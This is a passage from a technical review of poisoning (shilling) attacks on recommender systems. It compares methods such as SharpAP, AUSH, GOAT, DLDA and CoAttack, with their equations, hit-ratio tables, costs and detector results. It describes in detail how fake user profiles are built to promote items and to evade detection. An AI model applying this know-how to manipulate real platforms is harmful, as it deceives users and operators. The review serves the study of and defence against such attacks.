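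Here $\delta$ is the alteration and $\epsilon$ limits its size. As before, $\theta^*$ comes from training on the real and fake data together. Solving the middle problem exactly is impractical, so the attacker takes one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the attack's loss fastest, $\delta\approx\epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}/\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\|$. The attacker then computes the gradient for the fake profiles at the altered model, updates the profiles, retrains the substitute, and repeats. The resulting profiles work on a range of models close to the substitute.

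Xie and colleagues support the method with a bound. If the victim's parameters $\theta^v$ lie within $\epsilon$ of the substitute's, and $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change, then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^v)\le\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|+\frac{M\epsilon^2}2$$

An ordinary attack reduces only the first term on the right, whereas SharpAP reduces the first two. The condition is doubtful, though. Rotating all user and item embeddings together leaves every inner product unchanged but can change the parameters a lot, so even two training runs of the same model may not produce close parameters. A victim with a different architecture may not have comparable parameters. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

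In the main test, each attack tried to promote five random films by adding 60 fake users, with up to 38 clicks each, to MovieLens 1M. The table gives hit ratios for lists of 20, averaged over ten runs. BPR learns embeddings by ranking a user's chosen items above the rest. SGL and SimGCL add training tasks to graph models such as LightGCN.

| Victim | No attack | Random clicks | Tang and colleagues' attack | With SharpAP | Gain from SharpAP |
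|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (the substitute) | 6.14% | 6.20% | 7.43% | 7.83% | 5% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 2.96% | 3.33% | 4.34% | 30% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.16% | 4.91% | 6.42% | 31% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.75% | 1.96% | 2.29% | 17% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 1.59% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 15% |

SharpAP helped most when the victim model differed from the substitute, as intended. Against matrix factorisation itself, the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. The paper also reports gains of 48% for BPR and 27% for matrix factorisation, but these match the increase over an unattacked system. Adding the same step to four other gradient attacks raised the hit ratio for every victim on all three datasets.

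All the attacks in this test used the same number of accounts and the same limit on clicks, so the comparison with simple attacks is fair. Random clicks raised the hit ratio by at most 0.07 percentage points, and adding popular films to the profiles raised it by at most 0.16. The optimised attack without SharpAP raised it by between 0.25 and 1.29 points, which supports the hypothesis that computation increases exposure. In Xu and colleagues' test, however, random ratings beat the 2016 gradient attack. That test used unpopular targets, lists of 50 and three times the share of fake users, so the value of optimisation seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

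SharpAP added 4% to the running time of Tang and colleagues' attack, raising it from 465 to 483 seconds on one NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. Xie and colleagues' formula makes running time proportional to the number of users, so attacking a site with a million users and equally long histories would take about 21 hours on the same machine, if the data fitted in its memory.

Three defences reduced the effect of SharpAP without removing it. Against BPR, the hit ratio for lists of ten fell from 1.81% to 1.62% with a detector based on principal component analysis, which looks for users whose profiles follow a common pattern, and to 1.46% with the most effective defence. This was still higher than the 1.25% that the original attack achieved with no defence. In a plot of LightGCN's embeddings, the original attack's fake users formed tight clusters, while SharpAP's were scattered among real ones,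 which may explain why the defences were only partly effective. Tang and colleagues had seen similar clusters in one model's embeddings but not in another's, so a defender may need to check several models.

### What the attacker saves, and what remains uncertain

With a substitute model, an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's parameters or, in the later attacks, its algorithm, but the substitute does little to reduce the need for data. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, the attacker had all the real interactions, and even in the partial-knowledge tests the attacker had a substantial sample. An outsider can collect this much, with considerable work, from a site that publishes its users' reviews, but has little to train on when a shop keeps purchase histories private.

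The attacker has to train a model many times and can test the profiles only on the substitute before paying for the accounts. SharpAP narrows the gap between results on the substitute and on the real recommender, but the attacker has to choose a radius $\epsilon$ without knowing which value will work best. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the method turns back into the original attack, and if it is too large, the altered model no longer resembles a working recommender. Xie and colleagues compared radii by measuring the attack's effect on LightGCN as the victim, which a real attacker could not do. They also found that adding clicks to each profile strengthened the attack up to a point and then weakened it.

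Fake accounts may remain the larger expense. On Amazon-book, with 52,643 users and 91,599 items, a 1% attack requires 526 fake accounts and up to 30,000 clicks. Tang and colleagues' attack, with SharpAP added, raised the hit ratio for lists of 20 by 0.02 to 0.07 percentage points over no attack, depending on the recommender attacked, so about 13 to 38 more people would see one of the five promoted books.

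### The five points

- Knowledge: real ratings or clicks, complete in most tests and partial in some. Christakopoulou and Banerjee's and Fang and colleagues' attackers also know that the victim uses matrix factorisation; the later attacks can do without this.
- Accounts and ratings: 64 accounts in the approximate-gradient attack; 0.3% to 5% of real users, with 20 fillers each, in the influence-function attack; 60 accounts with up to 38 clicks each in the SharpAP test on MovieLens 1M.
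- Computation: repeated training of the substitute, about eight minutes on one graphics processor for MovieLens 1M, with 4% more for SharpAP.
- Effect: with 1% fake users, an HR@10 of 25.7% on Amazon Digital Music and 44.2% on Yelp when the attacker knew the model. With an unknown victim on MovieLens 1M, SharpAP raised HR@20 by between 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points over no attack.
- Detection: a classifier trained on the influence-function attack's own profiles cut the hit ratio of a 1% attack by 53% to 59%. Huang and colleagues' detector missed about 30% of their fake users, and a detector based on principal component analysis reduced SharpAP's hit ratio by about a tenth on BPR.

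## GOAT: sampled items and generated ratings as a compromise, 2021

Wu and colleagues, most of them at Chongqing University, doubted that many attackers would bother to compute profiles on a substitute model. They argue that simple attacks are weak because they choose items arbitrarily and draw ratings from a normal distribution. Stronger attacks, they argue, are harder to carry out because they often assume something about the victim model, as Christakopoulou and Banerjee's does. Many also compute a rating for every item in the catalogue, which makes them more expensive where each rating requires a purchase. They also tend to push ratings to the ends of the scale, which makes the profiles easier to detect.

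Their attack, GOAT, is a compromise that chooses items by sampling, as simple attacks do, and uses a neural network only for the ratings. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a survey that shares three authors with the GOAT paper. It adds invisibility to knowledge and cost as a third constraint on the attacker, because fake data do more harm the longer they go unnoticed.

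### AUSH: a real profile with a few ratings filled in

GOAT's closest forerunner is AUSH, which Lin and colleagues published in 2020. Both attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), as Christakopoulou and Banerjee had done. Its generator $G$ produces fake profiles, and its discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given profile is real. They train in turn on the same objective, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ to lower:

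$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb E_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_{z}[\log(1-D(z))]$$

Here $x$ is a real profile and $z$ is one that $G$ produced. If training goes well, the fakes become realistic enough that $D$ cannot distinguish them from real profiles.

A plain GAN is trained only to imitate users, not to promote an item. AUSH therefore uses a real user's profile as a template. The attacker keeps a random sample of that user's ratings as fillers and discards the rest. The generator then supplies ratings for a few selected items. For MovieLens 100K, Lin and colleagues selected the three most-rated films in the target's genre. Finally, the attacker gives the target the highest rating.

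Two further terms in the generator's training objective set the ratings of the selected items. With $\hat r_j$ for the generated rating of item $j$ and $r_j$ for the template user's own, they are

$$\sum_j(\hat r_j-r_j)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j(5-\hat r_j)^2$$

If the template user gave *Alien* a 2, the first term pulls the fake rating towards 2, which keeps the profile believable. The second term pulls the rating towards 5, which ties the profile to people who love the selected films, as in a segment attack.

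Lin and colleagues added 50 fake profiles with 94 ratings each to MovieLens 100K, equal to about 5% of the number of real users. The table gives HR@10 over all users for five random target films.

| Victim | AUSH | Average | Random | Segment | Plain GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 18.5% | 17.9% | 10.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Neural matrix factorisation | 17.0% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
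| User autoencoder | 20.1% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Item autoencoder | 9.9% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

AUSH did well against all four models, while the average attack almost failed against one of them. That consistency would be useful to an attacker who does not know the victim model. Lin and colleagues also tested rarely rated targets and two more datasets, from the film site FilmTrust and Amazon's car products. Over all users, at least one conventional attack had a higher hit ratio than AUSH in 16 of the 24 comparisons, including all eight on the Amazon data. These results are less favourable to AUSH than the paper's remark that conventional attacks may exceed it "in a few cases". The best conventional attack varied from case to case, so an attacker would have had to guess which to use.

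The adversarial part of AUSH did not make it more effective either. Against the item autoencoder, the complete method's hit ratio averaged 16.8% across random and rarely rated targets. A version without the discriminator reached 18.5%, and a version with only the adversarial objective reached 8.8%. The discriminator did help hide the attack, since detection varied more from target to target without it and the second rating term.

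### How GOAT builds a profile

GOAT also borrows from real users, but it takes only their choice of items and generates all the ratings.

The attacker first builds a graph of items, with a link between any two that at least one person has rated. A randomly chosen real user then serves as the template. If that user has rated $n$ items, the fake profile will contain

$$k=\min(n,\,o_g)$$

ratings besides those of the targets. The cap $o_g$ is 35 on the Chinese film site Douban and 18 on Ciao, so that about half of the real users have at least as many ratings as any fake one. Templates must have at least 8 ratings on Douban and 6 on Ciao. A Douban user with 20 ratings therefore yields a fake profile of 20, and a user with 200 yields one of 35.

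About 30% of the $k$ items are selected items, which must have at least eight ratings on the site. The rest are fillers, which need only about three. If the template user has not rated enough suitable items, the attacker takes others from the graph, preferring those linked to items already in the profile. One person could plausibly have bought all the resulting products, whereas random sampling would mix unrelated ones.

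The generator starts from $k$ random numbers. One small network turns each number into an embedding, and the embeddings form a table $H$. Another network produces a table $L_t$, and GOAT computes $L=L_tL_t^\top$, which gives the strength of the link between every pair of items in the profile. Multiplying $L$ by $H$ replaces each item's embedding with a weighted sum of all of them. This graph convolution prevents one rating from departing too far from the others. A last layer converts the sums into ratings.

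Training uses a variant of the GAN objective that is less likely to break down. The discriminator treats the items' average ratings $X$ as the real data, and the generator minimises

$$-D(G(Z))+\frac{\psi}{k}\,\|G(Z)-X\|^2$$

where $Z$ is the random input and $\psi=10$. The second term penalises ratings that are far from the averages.

The generator receives only random numbers, so its outputs do not correspond to particular items. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as a source of variety. With a squared penalty and no information about the item, the output with the lowest expected penalty is a value near the middle of the averages. In one of the two patterns the generator learned on Douban, all ratings do lie between 3 and 4. In the other, the selected items get somewhat higher ratings than the fillers.

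GOAT's training objective does not include the target item, so the attack is not optimised to promote it. The attacker adds the target afterwards with a fixed rating of 4, since a 5 might look suspicious. GOAT is therefore closer to an average attack with better-chosen items and smoother ratings than to the gradient attacks of Li or Fang and their colleagues.

### What each attack has to know

Wu and colleagues compared eight attacks by the knowledge each requires. The "mixed" attack combines several simple rules, as if uncoordinated attackers had each chosen their own.

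| Attack | Required knowledge |
|---|---|
| Random | Mean and variance of all ratings |
| Average | Mean and variance of each item's ratings |
| Bandwagon | Mean and variance of each item's ratings; which items are popular |
| Mixed | All of the above |
| GOAT | Mean rating of each item; which items each user has rated |
| AUSH, influence-function, approximate-gradient | Which items each user has rated, and the ratings |

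By this account, a GOAT attacker doesn't need to know individual ratings. This makes little difference in practice, because a page that shows what someone has reviewed usually shows the stars as well. GOAT still requires individual histories, which are a much larger demand than item statistics. Wu and colleagues say that part of the histories is enough, but they trained GOAT on 70% of the data, or about 626,000 ratings on Douban.

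Lin and colleagues, by contrast, say that AUSH requires no more prior knowledge than the conventional attacks. They assume that anyone can see all other users' ratings. Because this assumption gives every attack access to the same data, it does not show that AUSH needs as little data as an average attack does. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, which describes AUSH's successor Leg-UP, states explicitly that the attacker knows which items each user rated and the exact ratings.

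Wu and colleagues mainly advise sites to make users anonymous, so that an attacker can collect average ratings but not users' histories. A site would have to hide which ratings came from the same person. Replacing names with pseudonyms would not be enough, because GOAT can use a rating history without the user's name.

### Four victims, two datasets

The tests covered four recommenders. BPR is a ranking model, and APR adds small disturbances during BPR's training to make it more robust. NeuMF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, and NGCF passes embeddings along the graph of users and items. The target items had average ratings below 2 and appeared on nobody's recommendation list before the attack. The table shows HR@10 for one target on Douban with 5% fake users, or about 142 accounts.

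| Attack | BPR | APR | NeuMF | NGCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.02% | 0.41% | 4.23% | 0.12% |
| Average | 1.22% | 0.24% | 4.10% | 0.12% |
| Bandwagon | 0.65% | 0.28% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Mixed | 0.33% | 0.85% | 2.15% | 0.24% |
| Approximate-gradient | 2.84% | 10.48% | 0.73% | 0.24% |
| AUSH | 17.64% | 19.63% | 6.70% | 2.48% |
| Influence-function | 39.54% | 1.54% | 6.58% | 2.72% |
| GOAT | 63.55% | 88.66% | 11.17% | 3.09% |

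GOAT did best against every model, using the same number of accounts and ratings as the simple attacks. Against BPR, it reached 52 times as many users as the average attack. In Xu and colleagues' MovieLens test, an attack using average ratings had put unpopular films on almost everyone's list, but that test used lists five times as long and a catalogue about a tenth the size of those in the GOAT test.

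The equal rating budget put some of the attacks compared with GOAT at a disadvantage. Christakopoulou and Banerjee's approximate-gradient attack produced 47,900 ratings for 100 profiles, compared with 2,800 for GOAT, so Wu and colleagues discarded about 94% of its ratings at random to meet the budget. This comparison is fair for an attacker who must pay for each rating, but it shows little about how strong the attack would be if it had been designed with the limit in mind.

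GOAT's lead also depended on the target. When the fake users promoted ten films, GOAT's average hit ratio on BPR was 7.71%, compared with 7.47% for the influence-function attack. On Ciao, simple attacks sometimes did better than GOAT. With one target on BPR, the mixed attack reached 6.91% and GOAT 3.46%. With ten targets on NeuMF, random ratings reached 8.29% and GOAT 4.99%. These two results count against the hypothesis that more knowledge and computation bring more exposure, but most of the other comparisons support it.

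In the same NeuMF test, the average attack's hit ratio was 0.09%, about a ninetieth of the random attack's, although the two attacks choose items in the same way and differ only in their ratings. Either the ratings matter greatly or the results depend heavily on which items the attacker happens to draw. The four recommenders usually learn from which items a user has chosen and ignore the ratings. If Wu and colleagues ran them that way, only the choice of items can have affected the hit ratio. Wu and colleagues did not test GOAT's sampling without its neural generator, so it is unclear whether the generator improved the hit ratio at all.

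APR's vulnerability is surprising because the method is meant to add robustness. Wu and colleagues suggest that its training also helps the model fit the fake users. They may be right, but with ten targets on Douban, GOAT achieved only 2.78% on APR, less than on BPR. On Ciao, GOAT averaged 10.16% for ten targets, or about one target per list. Wu and colleagues conclude that it reached every user, but the average could equally mean that some users saw several targets and others none.

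The number of fake accounts mattered more than the choice between the two best methods. GOAT's hit ratio for the single Douban target on BPR was zero with 1% fake users, 3.17% with 3%, 30.23% with 4% and 63.55% with 5%. The influence-function attack with 5% did better than GOAT with 4%, using 28 more accounts. At 1%, no attack put that target on more than 0.16% of lists in any of the four models. APR on Ciao was an exception, but random ratings did better there than GOAT, with 6.08% against 5.67% for ten targets.

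### Hidden when weak, visible when strong

Wu and colleagues ran three detectors on the attacks with ten targets. The first used principal component analysis and needed no labelled examples. The second learned from labels for half the users. The third was fully supervised and used the popularity of the items in each profile. GOAT and AUSH were the hardest attacks to detect. Their extreme ratings made the approximate-gradient and influence-function attacks easier to detect.

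With a 1% share of fake users on Douban, the semi-supervised detector missed the fake users from every attack, even the simple ones. On Ciao, the popularity-based detector failed to detect GOAT and AUSH at shares up to 3%. Detection generally improved as the share grew, so GOAT was hardest to detect at the small shares where it had the least effect. The exception was the unsupervised detector, which caught hardly any fake users on Ciao at any share. Overall recommendation accuracy stayed about the same under attack and sometimes improved, perhaps because the sampled items added realistic data. An operator watching for a drop in quality would therefore not have noticed the attack.

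### Was it cheap?

Wu and colleagues support their claim of low cost with the time it took to generate 100 profiles for Douban on one GeForce GTX 1080 graphics processor.

| Attack | Time to generate 100 profiles | Ratings produced |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average, bandwagon, mixed | 0.004 to 0.007 s | 2,800 |
| AUSH | 0.05 s | 3,400 |
| Influence-function | 0.11 s | 9,700 |
| GOAT | 0.11 s | 2,800 |
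| Approximate-gradient | 56.7 s | 47,900 |

A tenth of a second is too short to include GOAT's training, which took about 12,000 rounds on Douban and 15,000 on Ciao. By comparison, Lin and colleagues limited AUSH to 150 adversarial rounds. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* lists GOAT among the attacks that need extensive preparation, and puts the training time of such learning-based methods at hours. But it gives no measured time for GOAT, and the comparison favors the paper's own attack, which needs no training.

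An attacker needs to train GOAT only once per site. Training doesn't involve the target item, so one generator could promote any number of items on that site, whereas AUSH needs a new generator for each target. Generation time depends only on the number of fake ratings, not on the size of the catalogue. GOAT takes little computation to run and needs few ratings, but it takes much more effort to prepare than an average attack because it requires user histories and training.

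GAN training can also make fake profiles worse, and an attacker may not notice. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, found that Leg-UP's GAN usually peaked in the first few rounds of adversarial training, after which the profiles got worse. They replaced parts of the network to stabilise it. They also had to give each fake user an age, gender or occupation, copied from real users, because a profile without these details would be less convincing in a recommender that uses them.

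### Diffusion models in place of GANs

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which are also behind many image generators. The attacker adds random noise to real data step by step and trains a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into new examples. *ToDA* (2024) used this method to generate fake users, guided by the target item. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* that these users cluster unnaturally around the target.

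Their own attack, DLDA, works on embeddings. The attacker trains an ordinary recommender on a random 25% of the interactions and takes the embedding $z_0$ of an active real user. After $t$ steps of noise, it becomes

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0. While learning to reverse this, the network also receives the embeddings of the target and of a real user who chose it. An extra term in the training objective pushes the fake users apart. To turn a finished embedding into a profile, the attacker scores every item against it, draws the number of clicks at random, keeps that many of the highest-scoring items and adds the targets.

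DLDA gets its embeddings from a trained model of the site's users and items, so the attacker still has to build something close to a surrogate, although DLDA does not compute gradients through it. Qiao and colleagues nevertheless say that DLDA avoids training a surrogate. They also call the attack black-box, although it requires a quarter of the data.

They tested it on the same Douban dataset with 1% fake users (about 28) and five unpopular targets. The table gives hit ratios for lists of 50. SimGCL, EGCF and LightCCF all add or adapt ideas from contrastive learning.

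| Victim | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | AUSH | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGCF | 0.02% | 0.33% | 0.23% | 0.26% | 0.80% |
| LightGCN | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.22% | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| SimGCL | 0.01% | 1.08% | 1.10% | 1.78% | 2.12% |
| EGCF | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.52% | 0.70% | 1.82% |
| LightCCF | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.46% | 0.58% | 0.91% |

DLDA had the highest hit ratio in every row and on both MovieLens datasets, which supports the hypothesis. The gains are small in absolute terms. The largest relative improvement on Douban, 160% over AUSH on EGCF, is 1.1 percentage points. Qiao and colleagues did not test GOAT, so there is no direct evidence on whether diffusion improves on it.

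Their evidence on stealth is mixed. They report anomaly scores for MovieLens 100K rather than a detector's precision and recall, and by several of these scores AUSH's fake users look more ordinary than DLDA's. But both attacks' fake users vary much less than real users do. The variance of their distances from the centre of the population is 0.005 for AUSH and 0.029 for DLDA, compared with 0.345 for real users. A detector that searches for outliers would miss both attacks, but one that searches for groups of unusually similar users might find them. Spreading the fake users out can also weaken the attack. On Douban, DLDA promoted its targets best without the term that pushes fake users apart.

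DLDA reportedly runs in 15 seconds, compared with 121 for CLeaR, a gradient attack with full access to the victim recommender. The formula given with DLDA's figure counts only the time spent generating fake users, so it excludes training, as does GOAT's timing.

### The five points

- Knowledge: for GOAT, which items each user has rated (70% of the data in the tests) and every item's average rating; no access to the model. AUSH also needs the individual ratings. DLDA needs a quarter of the interactions.
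- Accounts and ratings: for GOAT, 1% to 5% of real users, or about 28 to 142 accounts on Douban and 74 to 369 on Ciao, with 8 to 35 and 6 to 18 ratings each, plus the targets.
- Computation: 12,000 to 15,000 training rounds for GOAT, then about a tenth of a second per 100 profiles. DLDA requires a trained recommender and a trained diffusion model.
- Effect: with 5% fake users and one target on Douban, GOAT's HR@10 was 63.55% on BPR, 88.66% on APR, 11.17% on NeuMF and 3.09% on NGCF. With 1%, it was at most 0.04%.
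- Detection: GOAT and AUSH were harder to detect than the other attacks tested, but GOAT's fake users generally became easier to find at the injection ratios where it worked.

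## RecAD: cheap and costly attacks tested under one protocol, 2023

Published results for the same attack can differ widely. On Douban, with NGCF as the victim, AUSH reached 2.48% of users in Wu and colleagues' test but only 0.26% in Qiao and colleagues', even though the second test used longer recommendation lists. The second test also used fewer fake users and more targets. When test setups differ this much, a reader cannot rank two attacks whose inventors tested them separately.

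Even a fixed number of fake accounts is a larger share of users in a small dataset than in a large one. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) gives 50 as a typical number of fake users, which is 5.3% of the real users in MovieLens 100K but 0.8% in MovieLens 1M. Researchers also differ in which sparse users and items they remove and in what they let the attacker know. When they compare attacks, they may rely on code from one attack's inventors. For example, XMUDM's code collection *Shilling Attacks against Recommender Systems* comes from the group that developed AUSH and its successor Leg-UP, and it includes a framework for comparing Leg-UP with seven other attacks.

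*RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) is an open library that provides a common protocol for running attacks, recommenders and detectors on the same prepared data. It controls how much data each attacker sees, adds the fake profiles, optionally uses a detector to remove suspicious profiles, and retrains the attacked recommender.

### Three datasets, eight attacks and two missing settings

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Target's HR@50 before attack | HR@50 of an item drawn at random |
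|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 5,950 | 3,702 | 567,533 | 2.97% | 1.35% |
| Yelp | 54,632 | 34,474 | 1,334,942 | 3.75% | 0.15% |
| Amazon games | 3,179 | 5,600 | 38,596 | 0.03% | 0.89% |

The last column is 50 divided by the number of items. Before the attack, the Yelp targets were already far above that value, while almost nobody saw the Amazon ones.

Four of the attacks are heuristic: random, average, bandwagon and segment. A fifth, WGAN, is a GAN variant that imitates real users and has no attack goal. The other three are AUSH, AIA and Leg-UP. AIA is the library's name for Tang and colleagues' 2020 attack, which uses a substitute model to compute profiles. Like AUSH, Leg-UP starts from real users' profiles, but it trains three models together: a generator that produces the ratings, a discriminator trained to detect that they are fake, and a substitute recommender used to measure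 how well they promote the target.

*RecAD* labels the heuristic attacks and WGAN "white box", which in this protocol includes access to all the training data. AIA, AUSH and Leg-UP are grey-box attacks that use 20% of the data and no information about the victim model. In the example on the paper's code page, the attacker gets the ratings of a fifth of the users.

RecAD is meant to compare attacks fairly, but the paper omits the victim model and the number of fake users behind its main results, both of which are important. The library offers matrix factorisation, LightGCN and neural collaborative filtering as victims. Its examples use LightGCN, so the main results probably do too. The results for the unsupervised detectors, discussed below, imply about five fake users for every 100 real ones.

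### Most attacks pushed their targets down

| Attack | Data seen | MovieLens HR@10 | MovieLens HR@50 | Yelp HR@10 | Yelp HR@50 | Amazon HR@10 | Amazon HR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50% | 2.97% | 1.14% | 3.75% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Random | all | 0.50% | 2.28% | 0.78% | 2.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Average | all | 0.16% | 1.67% | 0.53% | 1.69% | 0.85% | 4.63% |
| Bandwagon | all | 0.59% | 2.67% | 0.66% | 2.57% | 0.50% | 5.23% |
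| Segment | all | 0.69% | 2.88% | 0.57% | 1.53% | 3.97% | 6.75% |
| WGAN | all | 0.23% | 1.49% | 1.43% | 2.54% | 16.46% | 20.43% |
| AIA | 20% | 0.78% | 4.59% | 1.87% | 4.65% | 4.41% | 42.78% |
| AUSH | 20% | 0.71% | 4.34% | 1.35% | 3.93% | 5.83% | 43.92% |
| Leg-UP | 20% | 0.94% | 2.83% | 0.68% | 1.62% | 18.47% | 22.86% |

On MovieLens and Yelp, all four heuristic attacks reduced the number of top-50 lists that included the target item. WGAN and Leg-UP did too, so resource-intensive attacks can also backfire. Only AIA and AUSH increased the number, and AIA's gain on Yelp was 0.9 percentage points, or about 490 users if the hit ratio covers all users. On Amazon, every attack except the random one increased the number, and AUSH put the target on 44% of lists.

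Wang, Ye and colleagues write that AIA and AUSH performed best on every measure and dataset, but their results contradict this. In top-ten lists on the Amazon dataset, Leg-UP and WGAN reached three to four times as many users as AIA or AUSH. The best choice of attack therefore depends on whether the attacker is aiming for the top ten or the top 50.

### How fake profiles can harm their own target

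Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute the random attack's failure to the randomness of its profiles. LightGCN's formula suggests a more specific explanation, if that was the victim. One step computes an item's embedding from the embeddings $e_u$ of its users:

$$e_i'=\sum_{u\in N_i}\frac{e_u}{\sqrt{|N_i|\,|N_u|}}$$

where $N_i$ is the set of users who chose item $i$ and $N_u$ the set of items that user $u$ chose. Each additional user increases the denominator for all the others.

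Suppose 20 genuine users chose the target, and each adds 1 to the sum in the direction of their shared taste. The target then scores $20/\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ for someone with that taste. Now 20 fake users also choose it. Their random fillers give them embeddings unrelated to that taste, so they add nothing in its direction. The score falls to $20/\sqrt{40}\approx3.2$, and other items can rank above the target. If the fake users had resembled the genuine ones, the score would have risen to $40/\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. Training also adjusts the embeddings, so the real effect may be larger or smaller.

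Fake profiles can't dilute the following of an item that has none, which fits the Amazon results. They also promote their filler items, which compete with the target for the same 50 places. This may especially weaken the bandwagon attack, because its selected items are already popular.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, where the attacked recommender used matrix factorisation. On data from the film site FilmTrust, five randomly chosen films had an average HR@50 of 20.7% before any attack. Random and average attacks lowered it to between 12% and 16%. When the targets were films with fewer than five ratings, the same attacks raised HR@50 from zero to at most 0.5%.

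### More computation, not more data

In the RecAD tests, the two attacks that raised HR@50 on every dataset had access to a fifth of the data, while the heuristic attacks had access to all of it, so a larger effect did not require access to more data. But the heuristic attacks use little of the data available to them. Even the average attack uses only a mean and a spread for each item. A fifth of Yelp's users is still almost 11,000 individual histories, if an outsider can collect them, and these include which items the same people choose, information that per-item averages leave out.

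The learned attacks need much more computation. RecAD reports no running times, but *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) does. It compares two heuristic attacks with AIA, which it calls the Rev Attack, and with Huang and colleagues' "poison model" attack. Each attack used 1% fake users to promote five little-known items that had not appeared on any top-50 list before the attack.

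Generating the heuristic profiles took seconds and didn't require a graphics processor. On the Gowalla and Yelp data, the other two attacks took hours on an NVIDIA A800 with 80 gigabytes of memory. On the news dataset MIND, which has 141,920 users, Huang and colleagues' attack took several days and AIA ran out of memory. The table gives hit ratios for recommendation lists of 50 items.

| Victim and data | Random | Bandwagon | Huang and colleagues' attack | AIA |
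|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.15% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| Matrix factorisation, MIND | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.02% | out of memory |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.23% | 0.64% | 0.23% | 0.72% |
| Neural matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.40% | 0.89% | 0.05% | 0.21% |

The bandwagon attack performed best twice, and AIA's lead over it on LightGCN was smaller than the variation between runs. In the first row, AIA took hours to compute and put each target in front of about 30 more people than random profiles did. An item drawn at random would have a hit ratio of 0.12% to 0.14% on these datasets. Many of the attacks therefore did little better than chance, and some did worse. These results give the hypothesis weak support at best.

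### What a larger share of the data adds

Wang, Ye and colleagues also varied the share of the data available to AIA and Leg-UP. Both attacks became more effective as the share grew, apart from a slight irregularity for AIA at 50%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested more attacks in this way, but not AIA or Leg-UP. Their attacker knew that the victim used matrix factorisation and trained a copy of the model on the available data. They added 3% as many fake users as there were real ones, and each fake user rated as many items as an average user. The table gives HR@50 for five randomly chosen films, averaged over 30 runs, when the attacker saw 20% or all of the data.

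| Attack | FilmTrust, 20% | FilmTrust, all | MovieLens 100K, 20% | MovieLens 100K, all | MovieLens 1M, 20% | MovieLens 1M, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 20.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random | 16.0% | 15.6% | 8.6% | 12.9% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Average | 11.7% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 26.7% | 20.5% | 33.9% |
| AUSH | 14.7% | 36.7% | 19.5% | 38.0% | 22.6% | 37.5% |
| Gradient, 2016 | 11.1% | 18.2% | 22.4% | 18.1% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
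| Influence-function | 73.0% | 47.6% | 15.7% | 34.9% | 6.7% | 32.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 38.3% | 54.1% | 25.4% | 45.3% | 22.4% | 26.8% |
| CoAttack | 56.8% | 73.8% | 33.1% | 48.7% | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| GCoAttack | 81.2% | 88.4% | 35.5% | 59.3% | 26.6% | 33.6% |

More data usually made the attacks more effective, as Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude, but the gradient attack lost more than half its effect on MovieLens 1M, and the influence-function attack lost a third on FilmTrust. The average attack improved a lot on both MovieLens datasets, probably because an average computed from a few ratings is unreliable. It did slightly better than every optimised attack except AUSH when it had all the data on MovieLens 1M.

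The choice of target film affected the results on that dataset more than the choice of attack. For films with fewer than five ratings, every attack achieved an HR@50 of at least 74%, and the average attack reached 93% to 96%. Testing only such films could therefore make almost any attack look highly effective.

The last two rows are the study's own attacks. With one model per fake account, Huang and colleagues' method needs about 180 training runs for a 3% attack on MovieLens 1M. CoAttack optimises all the fake profiles together in one training run, by adding the attack's loss to the recommender's:

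$$\min_{\hat R,\,\theta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(R,\theta)+\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(R\cup\hat R,\theta)$$

It did better than Huang and colleagues' attack in five of the six columns despite needing far fewer training runs, so more computation doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, even among optimised ones. GCoAttack repeats the process against a recommender whose built-in defence has three models supply one another with extra training ratings. GCoAttack had the highest hit ratio in every column but the last.

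### A different victim can reverse the order

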